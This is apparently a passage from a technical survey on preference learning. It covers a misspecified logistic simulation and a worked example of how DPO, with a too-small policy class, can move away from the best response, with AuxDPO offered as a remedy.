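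Cheng and Duchi simulated a misspecified logistic model with three classes and two features. The true parameters were (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Label probabilities followed the logistic model when the vector of the first two scores had length 3 or less. For longer vectors, they divided the scores by ten before applying the model. With scores of (4, 0, 0), for example, this lowers the first class's probability from about 96% to 43%, but that class remains the most probable.

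Cheng and Duchi used 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 labels per example and measured the distance between the fitted and true directions. They ran one version with 10,000 examples in every setting and another with 640,000 labels in total. In the second version, the number of examples fell from 640,000 with one label each to 625 with 1,024 each. They ran 100 trials for each setting, and present the results as confirming that the fitted direction converges to the true one as the number of labels per example grows.

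### When DPO's policy class is too small

In DPO, the restriction is on the policy, and it can cause failures even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the reward, among those the policy class can express, whose win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Pairs that judges compare more often again get more weight, so if the class can't express the true reward, the reward DPO finds depends on how often judges compare each pair.

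The example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely. DPO's scores for this policy are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a common shift.

If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting βθ close to 1. With β = 1, the probability of response 2 falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If judges compare response 2 equally often with each of the others, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction, even with unlimited data, whenever comparisons of 1 with 3 exceed about 65% of the total.

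RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, because it chooses among the same policies by their average reward and KL penalty. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), both methods can recover the optimal policy under ideal conditions, and with unlimited data and exact optimization, any gap between them depends on which functions their reward and policy classes can represent. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when the policy class lacks the optimal policy, training may converge to the policy that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to the optimal policy.

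A larger policy class removes this failure, but not the error that Wills and colleagues measure with triangle-curl, which remains even with unrestricted scores. When the class stays small, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to move its solution towards RLHF's. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.
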